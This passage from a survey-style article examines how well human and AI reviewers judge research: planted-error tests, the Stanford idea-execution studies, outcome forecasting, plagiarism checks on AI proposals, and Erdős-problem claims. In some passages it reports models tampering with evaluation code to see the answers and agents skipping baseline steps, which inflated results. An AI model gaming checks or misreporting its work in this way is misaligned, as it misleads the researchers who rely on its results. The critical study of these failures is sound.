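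The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed the details of a study's advance registration and the statement that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. The unequal move limits in the invented game-playing paper are the same kind of omission.

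Litvak did not measure false positives, which are reports of errors that aren't there. The best system wrote about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors in each. Nobody checked whether its other comments were right, and some may have been, because the original papers had flaws too. Pooling the reviews from all eleven systems would have meant reading 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Litvak warns that differences of a few errors between systems mean little, and did not check all 100 planted errors by hand.

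*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured false positives by giving AI reviewers unaltered preprints as well as copies with planted errors. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, with at most four errors in any copy. They tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which retrieves cited papers and checks mathematics and numbers with software. Skepthical caught 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 77 per cent in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61 and 81 per cent. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent on the unaltered copies, but this measure counted only clear claims of error, not tentative ones. Language models made most of these judgments, and the researchers compared them with a human annotator's on only one paper.

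The choice of model made the biggest difference. Given the same one-sentence request to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60 per cent of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12 per cent. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37 per cent but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two small models that other developers had trained for reviewing caught less than 3 per cent of the errors in either field.

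In astrophysics, most systems had particular trouble with misrepresented citations, which a reviewer can confirm only by reading another paper. Skepthical, the only system that always retrieved the cited papers, caught 47 per cent of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27 per cent. In machine learning, three systems that did not always retrieve the cited papers caught between 58 and 60 per cent. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know the machine learning literature better. Detecting a mismatch between a paper and its code also requires evidence from outside the manuscript, and prior knowledge is unlikely to help if the code is new.

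The best AI reviewers caught more than twice the share of errors that the *BMJ* referees did, but they reviewed different papers with different errors. Their tasks also differed. A referee advises an editor and can reasonably stop after finding a fatal flaw, while a model can write 51 comments on one paper. McAleese and colleagues compared people and models on the same planted errors, but only in code.

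### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers can make planted errors as easy or as hard to find as they like, as Litvak's discarded first set illustrates. In the OpenAI study, people had more trouble finding the planted bugs than the natural bugs in code that ChatGPT wrote. But a human rater had already spotted the natural bugs, so the selection favored easy ones.

Errors that survive into print may be harder to find than planted ones, because they have already escaped the authors and anyone who reviewed the paper before publication. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) describes a test on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of them, and its precision (the share of its reports that were right) was 6 per cent. The true precision may be higher, since the model could have reported real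 errors that nobody had yet documented. Newer models would probably do better, so the difference between natural and planted errors probably explains only part of the gap between this result and Litvak's 71 per cent.

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which human referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real reports of randomised trials. Referees in the *BMJ* trial identified 30 per cent of the planted major errors, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because missing details are a different problem from faulty methods.

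The share of errors a system catches also depends on how common each kind of error is. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly over categories, but nobody knows how often each category occurs in real papers. If omissions are common, a system that catches 71 per cent of Litvak's errors could catch a much smaller share in real papers. AI-written papers may have a different mix of errors, including the mismatches with code and logs that the FARS reviewers had to look for. The medical trials did not test for these mismatches.

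Medical referees are also an imperfect guide to machine-learning reviewers. Schroter and colleagues chose trials of ways to organise clinical work, so that referees from any branch of medicine could judge them. Many machine-learning papers depend on proofs, benchmarks or long programs, and their reviewers may lack the expertise or time to check them. Knowing how to spot biased randomisation in a clinical trial also doesn't particularly help a referee notice that test data have leaked into training.

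None of these trials gave human reviewers a complete AI-written paper with planted errors, so they don't show how often reviewers would catch errors in such papers. In all the trials on papers, researchers altered only the manuscript, so they did not test whether reviewers catch faults that exist only in the code. To measure how often reviewers catch each kind of fault, researchers could plant faults in the text of some AI-written papers and in the code of others, include some sound papers, and give only half the reviewers the code and logs.

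## Idea ratings followed through to execution

When reviewers score an untested research idea for expected effectiveness, they are predicting how well its experiments will go. Checking that prediction can take weeks of skilled work per idea, and most evaluations of AI-generated ideas stop at the ratings. A group at Stanford University collected ratings of the same ideas before and after researchers had turned them into finished projects.

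### Human and AI ideas under blind review

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) started by collecting only ratings of ideas. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, to write one idea each, and 79 to review the ideas. Twenty-four people did both, so the study had 104 participants. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, which take little computing power to test. The team planned from the start to have people carry out some of the ideas.

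The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. For each of seven topics, including factuality, coding and social bias, the agent retrieved related papers and wrote 4,000 rough ideas. It removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200, and ranked these by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers saw three sets of 49 ideas: one written by people, one of the agent's highest-ranked ideas, and one that Si chose by hand from the agent's output. Seventeen ideas were in both AI sets.

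Reviewers might have preferred one source for its subject matter or its prose, so the team controlled for both. Each time a human writer picked a topic, the agent supplied an idea on it too. The writers and the agent filled in the same template, with sections for a problem, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and Si checked by hand that the human ones had lost no content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell human ideas from AI ideas were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were longer, however, averaging about 1,190 words against 900.

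The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea, and spent about half an hour on each review. The table shows the average score per idea on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas, agent's ranking | AI ideas, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
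| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Reviewers who rated both kinds gave the agent's top-ranked ideas an average of 0.94 points more for novelty than the human ideas. AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and higher on expected effectiveness, but neither difference was significant in any of the three tests.

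The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submission in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on. The study therefore compared the agent's top-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary human ones.

Reviewers agreed little about individual ideas. To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 66.0 per cent for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9 per cent for papers on language models submitted to ICLR in 2024, where reviewers could also read the results.

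Low agreement among reviewers is a bigger problem for choosing which idea to run than for comparing the groups, because individual errors mostly cancel out in averages over 49 ideas. The overall score was also a poor guide to feasibility. It correlated at only 0.10 with feasibility, compared with 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty.

### Forty-three finished projects

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named their preferred topics, and the team randomly assigned them an idea from those topics without revealing its source. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. Each submitted code and a four-page paper.

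Another 58 researchers then reviewed the projects blind. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five for most projects, using a form similar to the earlier one. The table compares the average scores for the same ideas before and after execution.

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
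| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas led on all four scores before execution, each by a statistically significant margin, but trailed on all four afterwards. In effectiveness, a lead of 1.17 points became a deficit of 0.66.

On the review form, an effectiveness score of 3 means that a method mostly performs on a par with existing ones, and a 5 means that its results are mixed. The average AI project scored between the two. An overall score of 3 is a clear rejection at a major conference, a 4 is also a rejection, and a 6 is just above the acceptance threshold. The average human project scored 3.97 overall, so it would have been rejected too.

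The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The evidence that the AI projects ended up worse is weaker. When Si and colleagues treated each project as one data point, none of the differences between AI and human projects after execution was significant. When they treated each of the 181 reviews as a data point, the AI projects scored significantly lower on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. Reviews of the same project are not independent, so the test by project is safer. It supports the conclusion that the AI ideas lost their lead, but leaves open whether they fell behind.

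For anyone choosing among ideas from a single source, the correlation between scores before and after execution within each group matters more. Among the AI ideas, it was −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 overall. Among the human ideas, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. On these figures, running the highest-rated ideas would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

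But with so few projects, these correlations are too imprecise to rule out a modest link between idea scores and outcomes. For the AI ideas' overall score, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.48 to 0.32. Noise in the reviews also weakens any correlation. If single reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, about the level at machine-learning conferences, and each idea has two reviews before execution and four after, the two averages would correlate at no more than about 0.54, even if the better ideas always became the better projects.

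### What reviewers could see only afterwards

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written comments by subject to find out why the scores had fallen. Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed they would work. One wrote that an AI idea about confidence-guided prompting would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the ideas were executed, almost all reviewers discussed the results and often based their scores heavily on them. One reviewer gave "Empathetic Cascading Networks", another AI idea, a low overall score because it did not clearly beat a simple prompt asking for empathy.

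Reviewers of the finished experiments also found problems that idea reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. They complained of missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and methods that seemed unlikely to work in other settings. One noticed that a project on bias used different metrics from earlier work, which made the results hard to compare.

These comments explain why scores might fall after execution, but they don't fully explain why scores for the AI ideas fell further, since the human projects faced the same scrutiny. One possible reason is that experienced researchers discard ideas they expect to fail before they write anything down. In the 2024 reviews, reviewers said some human ideas were unlikely to be groundbreaking but would probably work, and criticised some AI ideas for unrealistic assumptions and unsuitable datasets. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

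The people who carried out the AI ideas may also have changed them for the worse. The rules forbade substantial changes to the proposed method, and participants had to list every other change for the team to check. One idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the details of the method, and the team dropped it. Participants made an average of 3.1 changes to each remaining AI idea and 2.9 to each human idea, mostly involving datasets, models, metrics and prompt wording. Some changes were unavoidable, as when an AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist.

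Reviewers also rated how closely each finished paper followed an outline of the original idea. The average rating was 6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ideas, where 6 means "reasonably faithful". Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 in both groups.

The team found one kind of change that affected only AI ideas. Six of these ideas included human evaluation of the outputs, which participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts assess whether a model's answers suited different cultures, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The participant used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished project criticized the lack of human evaluation.

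The team repeated the analysis without the six ideas to see whether these substitutions explained the result. Scores for the remaining AI ideas fell slightly further, by 1.92 points for effectiveness and 2.01 overall, so the substitutions don't account for the gap. They also show that reviewers can give a proposal credit for an experiment that is unlikely to be funded.

### Luck in the first ratings

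Some of the fall was probably regression to the mean. An unusually high score tends to be partly due to luck, so a second measurement is likely to be lower even if nothing has changed. The 2024 ratings allow a rough check because they include all the ideas that the 43 came from.

The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas. The 19 human ideas carried out had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49 human ideas. The team had assigned ideas at random, so it was apparently by chance that the AI ideas carried out had unusually high ratings and the human ideas unusually low ones. Dropouts may have contributed, since 66 people started the task and only 43 finished. Nearly all of the others left for personal reasons.

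If differences in ratings within each group were pure luck, a new panel reading the same proposals, with no experiments, would have scored the AI ideas only 0.38 to 0.47 points ahead in effectiveness, down from 1.17. That is a drop of 0.7 to 0.8 points. In the actual study the lead swung by 1.83 points, so luck in the first ratings explains at most roughly 40 per cent of the swing. It explains almost none of the change in novelty, because the ideas people carried out had about the same novelty scores as the full sets.

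With only 19 projects in one group and 24 in the other, a few unusually good or bad ones can also move the averages, as can differences between the people who carried them out. Participants spent an average of 113 hours on a human idea and 94 on an AI idea, though those with AI ideas said they knew their topics better. Random assignment makes a large systematic difference between the groups less likely, but it doesn't remove chance differences in skill or effort.

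The AI ideas came from a June 2024 model. Newer models may produce better ideas, or they may just write more convincing proposals. Either change would raise scores before execution, but only better ideas would raise them afterwards, so the gap between the two scores may have narrowed or widened since. All the ideas were about prompting, and reviewers may find it easier or harder to predict results in fields where experiments take years or need laboratory work.

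### A second opinion is still an opinion

Scores given after execution are a better guide to an idea's worth than scores given before it, but they come from the same kind of people and are noisy in the same way. Reviewers had the code and spent an average of 52 minutes on each review, which is enough to read four pages and look through a repository but rarely enough to audit a program or rerun its experiments. If a bug had inflated a project's results, its effectiveness score would probably have been too high.

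The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty after execution, even though carrying out an idea cannot change whether somebody published it earlier. The second panel may have found related work that the first missed. The form also asked whether the idea brought fresh insights, and disappointing results could reasonably lower that part of the score. Or the first panel may have treated unfamiliar terms and ambitious plans as signs of originality. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, and neither panel's average rules out that an idea was copied from an existing paper.

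In a smaller study, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) paired ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. In a blind comparison of 26 pairs, a judge that read only the final text preferred the untested rewrite in ten. Access to related literature did not prevent this. The ten choices were not necessarily all mistakes, because some of the rewrites might have worked better than the originals. But the researchers had revised their ideas in response to experiments, and a judge cannot tell from the final text alone which details came from those experiments.

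### Can experts pick the winner?

Benchmark results provide a standard that does not require a second panel. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from their descriptions and asked which method had done better on most of the benchmarks, with at least three benchmarks per pair. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, which reduced the risk that differences in experimental set-up had decided the outcome.

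The human test used 45 pairs on five NLP topics, with five researchers for each topic, who spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), no better than chance. Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0 per cent, but Wen and colleagues identified those researchers from their answers to the same questions, so the figure overstates their accuracy.

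Individual researchers sided with their group's majority 75.1 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with agreement on conference decisions. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would side with their majority 69 per cent of the time. The experts therefore agreed only slightly more often than chance, and their shared judgements didn't help them predict the results.

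Mathematical complexity seems to have misled some people. Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had done worse, and found that people often chose that method. This fits the 2024 idea ratings, in which excitement mattered far more than feasibility.

The researchers also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 64.4 per cent of the 45 pairs right, seven more pairs than the human majority. On the full test of 1,585 pairs from several areas of AI, it reached 77 per cent. Without the training, the same model got about 52 per cent right, and other leading models did little better. However, an answer counted as wrong if the model changed its choice of method when the order of the two descriptions changed. Guessing at random each time would score 25 per cent under this rule, so the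 untrained models were probably better at the task than their scores suggest.

Wen and colleagues then tested the trained system on 33 new ideas from the Stanford execution study, before those projects were public. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline, and was right on 21 of them (63.6 per cent). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system can predict the success of new ideas.

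In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores that different methods have achieved on a benchmark. After training, a small model picked the better method 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for the much larger GPT-5. They report that the skill carried over to newer benchmarks outside NLP. But many pairs combine methods from different papers, and one team may have tuned its method more than the other. The main test also covers the same years as the training data, which makes it easier than predicting the results of future work.

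For some experiments, experts can tell when their predictions are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (2026) asked scientists to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences and to rate how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. They were right about 20 per cent of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from 5 per cent on the questions they rated least feasible to 80 per cent on those they rated most feasible. The language models in the study showed no such pattern, although some were slightly more accurate overall than the scientists.

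If the same holds for research ideas, reviewers could give more useful scores by saying which outcomes they cannot predict. The confidence scores on conference forms cover the whole review instead, and Shah found them uninformative. Neither Stanford study reports whether more confident reviewers made better predictions.

### Newer models and measured outcomes

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on 269 ideas for changing the programs that solve eight machine-learning competition tasks. Each model received the current code, its score, the idea and the exact code change, then predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82 per cent of the time, and Kimi K3 was the least accurate, at 69 per cent.

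Opus 5.5's predictions explained 49 per cent of the variance in outcomes (a correlation of 0.70). Using the best-of-n calculation, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea it rated highest would achieve, on average, about 70 per cent of the gain from the best one. All five models underestimated large changes, and their accuracy varied widely between tasks. The three strongest did worse when given only the idea without the code change, so reviewers have reason to ask for an implementation when one exists.

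The correlation of 0.70 is far higher than any in the Stanford execution study, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of small changes to working programs as a single number. In half the cases they asked for ideas that would lower the score, to balance the sample. Recognising a bad change is easier than finding the best of many promising ideas, so the 82 per cent may overstate how well the model would select ideas. The study did not include human forecasters.

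### Running every idea instead

If ratings predict outcomes poorly, one alternative is to automate experiments so that every candidate idea can be tested. Si and his colleagues tried this in 2024 with an agent that wrote code for its own ideas, but found the results misleading because the agent often skipped or altered steps in the baseline or the proposed method. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returned to the problem with newer models and a system that could run hundreds of ideas in parallel. Its two tasks were to train a small language model from scratch more quickly and to improve a small model's mathematical reasoning through further training.

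On the first task, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a valid result for over 90 per cent of their own ideas. A completed run doesn't measure an idea's quality, and a run may fail because of the model that wrote the code. On the mathematics task, 84 per cent of Sonnet's ideas produced a result when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42 per cent did when GPT-5 wrote it. The choice of coding model mattered less in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where two models each implemented the same 66 ideas and got nearly the same score for 58 of them. Those ideas concerned smaller programs, and many specified exact settings.

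The system then used results to guide a ten-round search, in which it combined ideas that had beaten the baseline and generated entirely new ones. The best method for mathematics raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the 68.8 per cent scored by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other task, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. Some models soon stopped finding improvements.

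Using results as a reward for training the idea generator worked less well. The average idea improved but the best one did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. A high average would be misleading for someone hoping for a discovery, because one excellent idea is worth more to them than many modest ones.

Experimental scores can also contain hidden flaws that reviewers miss. During early development, Si and colleagues repeatedly found that models had changed the program so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict, which inflated its score. The team then froze the evaluation settings and checked predictions one word fragment at a time, and on the mathematics task it barred the system from changing the evaluation code. These precautions suit tasks with one agreed measure and an evaluation program that outsiders can lock. Many research questions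 have neither, so someone has to judge whether the experiment tested the idea.

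## Originality ratings checked against the literature

An experiment can show whether an idea works, but not whether somebody has already published it. Reviewers in the 2024 Stanford study gave AI ideas higher novelty scores than human ones, but the scores don't show which earlier work the reviewers had in mind. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) showed experts ideas from the same system and asked which existing paper each one resembled.

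### Asking for a source

Gupta and Pruthi collected 50 documents written by AI systems. They used the Stanford group's public code to generate 36 of them, all proposals on topics in natural language processing. To save money, they had the system write 500 rough ideas per topic instead of 4,000. The other 14 were examples that developers had published: four proposals from the Stanford study and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that carries out projects from idea to paper.

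The researchers recruited 13 experts, mostly PhD students and recent graduates, through their professional networks. For each topic, an expert in it picked three of five new proposals to examine. Two experts examined the 14 published examples. In the instructions, the researchers told the experts to doubt that language models can produce novel research and to look for the original paper as proof. They also revealed the study's hypothesis that the proposals contained significant plagiarism. Papers counted as sources only if they were published by April 2024, when the training data of the underlying model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ended.

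When an expert gave a score of 4 or 5 for overlap, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source paper's authors and adjusted the score according to their reply. The table shows the scores after these adjustments.

| Score | Overlap with earlier work | Documents | Scores settled by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Method maps one-to-one onto one or two papers | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Large part of the method combines two or three papers | 9 | 5 |
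| 3 | Decent similarity, no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely novel | 2 | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. Source authors confirmed such a score for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 per cent. Including another six that scored 4 or 5 but whose source authors could not be reached raises the share to 36 per cent. If those authors had agreed as often as the ones who replied, the share would be about 32 per cent.

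Source authors lowered six of the 18 scores they settled, each to a 2 or 3, so the instructions to look for plagiarism did produce false alarms. Source authors are not neutral judges either, because they gain credit when others accept that their paper came first. Experts who could choose three proposals out of five may also have chosen the ones that reminded them of a paper. But the experts had limited time to search, and Gupta and Pruthi think 24 per cent is probably an underestimate.

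More seriously, the experts did not examine any human proposals. The same search might have found borrowing in some of the human ideas in the Stanford study, so we cannot conclude from the 24 per cent figure that AI systems borrow more than researchers do.

The examples that developers chose to publish did no better than the new proposals. Five of the 14 had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 36 new ones. One of the five was a Stanford proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which describes a way to estimate the uncertainty of a language model's answers. It matched a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun step by step. Where the paper has a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly the items in a network are linked, the proposal has a "resonance graph". Lin, Trivedi and Sun confirmed the match.

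Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. The match alone is weak evidence of that, since a model asked for a new idea could restate a method in new words without anything like an intent to hide it. Si answered questions from Gupta and Pruthi, but their paper includes no response from him or the developers of The AI Scientist to the findings. People also disagree about what to call such overlap. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) mention it in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a study of flaws in AI research systems, alongside reports of AI papers that reuse ideas without credit. They note that such reports raise the question of how to define plagiarism.

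Asking for a source instead of a novelty score lets other people check the answer. The source authors could compare two texts and overturn a mistaken accusation, but they would have no such comparison for checking a novelty score of 8 out of 10. However, a source search is a narrower test. Sixteen of the 50 documents got a 3 for overlap, and a reviewer could reasonably give some of those a good novelty score for combining familiar parts in a new way. The Stanford ratings are therefore compatible with the 24 per cent figure, since AI ideas can seem newer than human ones on average even if about a quarter of them closely follow existing papers.

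### Software that looks for copies

The Stanford system already had a filter for unoriginal ideas. A language model wrote queries for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and compared each proposal with the ten most relevant papers it found. The filter removed only about 1 per cent of proposals. The documents that later got a 5 for overlap had passed this kind of check.

To find out why such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. They then gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each disguised proposal with its source, and each model recognised 89 per cent of the pairs. When the models had to find the source themselves through Semantic Scholar, GPT-4o detected 69 per cent and Claude 51 per cent. Most of the difficulty was in finding the right paper, not in comparing it with the proposal.

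OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, did worse, catching none of the 36 disguised proposals Gupta and Pruthi tried. On the real documents with confirmed overlap, OpenScholar suggested the source paper once and Turnitin never did. These tests used only copied proposals, so they did not measure how often a detector wrongly flags original work. The models tested are also old, and later ones have found papers that specialists missed.

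### "Open" problems with published answers

In mathematics, correctness and originality are easier to judge separately, because a mathematician can check a proof step by step without knowing whether someone has already proved the same result.

Many recent claims about AI and mathematics concern problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,100 of them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already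 contained the answers. The Decoder noted that Weil's post, now deleted, made it sound as though the model had produced the proofs itself.

"Open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Weil took it to mean that nobody had solved the problem. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney later listed the ten problems in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), along with ten more for which the model had found published partial progress. They note that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved, so finding the earlier papers was useful even though it produced no new mathematics.

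### Two hundred graded answers

Announcements like Weil's cover only successes. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) also reports the number of failures. In December 2025 their team at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. After checking its own answers, Aletheia returned 212 as potentially correct.

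Mathematicians then graded the 212 answers. Most of the graders were not specialists in the relevant area, so they first narrowed the list to 27 candidates with a quick, less accurate check. Specialists examined these closely and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new. The graders reached a verdict on 200 answers and found the other 12 too ambiguous to mark.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
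|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question, solution already in the literature | 8 | 4.0% |
| Correct for the intended question, no earlier solution found | 5 | 2.5% |

Sixty-three answers were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Many of the other 50 relied on an unintended reading that made the problem trivial, often because Aletheia did not have the site's definitions. In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had stated it wrongly. Software that checks proofs line by line would have passed such an answer, because it tests whether a proof establishes the statement it is given.

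For five of the eight known solutions, Aletheia had pointed to the published answer. For the other three, it worked out a solution, and people later found an earlier one. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) later moved another problem into this second group, which left four answers with no known predecessor. Counting those four, Aletheia had worked out eight solutions itself, and the other four were already in the literature.

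As many as nine solutions had once appeared to be new. That number fell because the team and outside experts searched the literature further, not because anyone found errors in the proofs. Feng and colleagues describe this last stage, which also included checking the intended meaning of each problem, as the longest and hardest part of the project.

Some of the earlier solutions were in places few people would look. A 1981 paper had answered one problem in a passing remark, apparently written without the knowledge that Erdős had posed it. Aletheia found a simple counterexample to another problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one with the help of Harmonic's Aristotle system. That problem then turned out to be almost identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A search for Erdős's name would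 probably have missed both sources.

Feng and colleagues have rarely seen human mathematicians duplicate published results in this way. They suspect that it happens often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions are so simple that they would have drawn little attention if a person had found them. Many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The one-in-two rate is therefore weak evidence about harder or better-known problems.

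*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports a larger count from a public wiki on AI and the Erdős problems. The totals run to the end of June 2026 and cover work in which people played no significant part. The wiki listed 57 problems for which nobody had found comparable literature and 24 for which somebody had found it afterwards. Those 24 are about 30 per cent of the total, and the share could rise because people have had less time to search for predecessors of the newest results. The wiki also depends on what people choose to report.

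Models sometimes do more than rediscover known results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open problems selected in advance for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each problem and a formal check of every solution. It concludes that a current AI system can resolve open problems of genuine mathematical interest on its own. The formal checks do not cover originality, but specialists are less likely to have missed an earlier solution to a problem they care about.

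### Why an unfamiliar source raises the score

Specialists may not know what is standard in a neighbouring field, so a borrowed idea can look original to them. Language models make this more likely because they train on far more text than any reviewer has read and can draw on work that no one on the panel has seen.

Suppose a system produces 100 ideas, of which 30 closely follow published work, 15 from the reviewers' own field and 15 from other fields. Each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a source in their field and a 5 per cent chance of recognising one outside it. If three reviewers judge independently, they will together miss about one of the sources in their field and 13 of those outside it. About 84 ideas will then pass as new, including about 14 (17 per cent) that closely follow published work.

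Adding three more reviewers from the same field lowers that share only to about 14 per cent. Adding one from the other field, with the chances reversed, lowers it to about 8 per cent, so the panel's range of reading matters more here than its size.

A proposal can also score higher for originality by leaving out a citation, because reviewers who don't know what to compare it with may credit it with inventing a method it has only renamed. None of the documents in which Gupta and Pruthi's experts found strong overlap acknowledged the original work. A developer who generates thousands of ideas and keeps those with the highest novelty scores could therefore end up favouring borrowed ideas whose sources are hard to recognise.

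### What a literature search can settle

An earlier paper with the same result proves that the new work was not first, but deciding how similar two results must be still takes judgement. For the problem that the DeepMind team later reclassified, for example, the team had at first counted Aletheia's answer as a new partial solution, while remarking that the argument was well known to experts and at the level of an exercise for graduate students.

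Finding the same solution in an earlier paper does not show how the system arrived at its answer. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it had not taken its rediscovered solutions directly from the published ones. But the model could have absorbed the published solutions during training, from the original papers or some other text, and this would not appear in the logs. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". To rule it out, researchers need a solution that the model cannot have seen.

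A test called FirstProof came close to this in February 2026. Mathematicians released ten solved problems from their own research but kept the solutions offline until the deadline, apart from a sketch of one already on the web. A majority of the experts consulted judged that Aletheia had solved six, though they were split on one. One of the six had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book, and Aletheia solved it in a different way from the mathematicians. Feng and colleagues say they would have considered the solution worth publishing if nobody had solved the problem before. Aletheia's solution was a rediscovery, but a literature search before the deadline would have wrongly suggested that it was the first.

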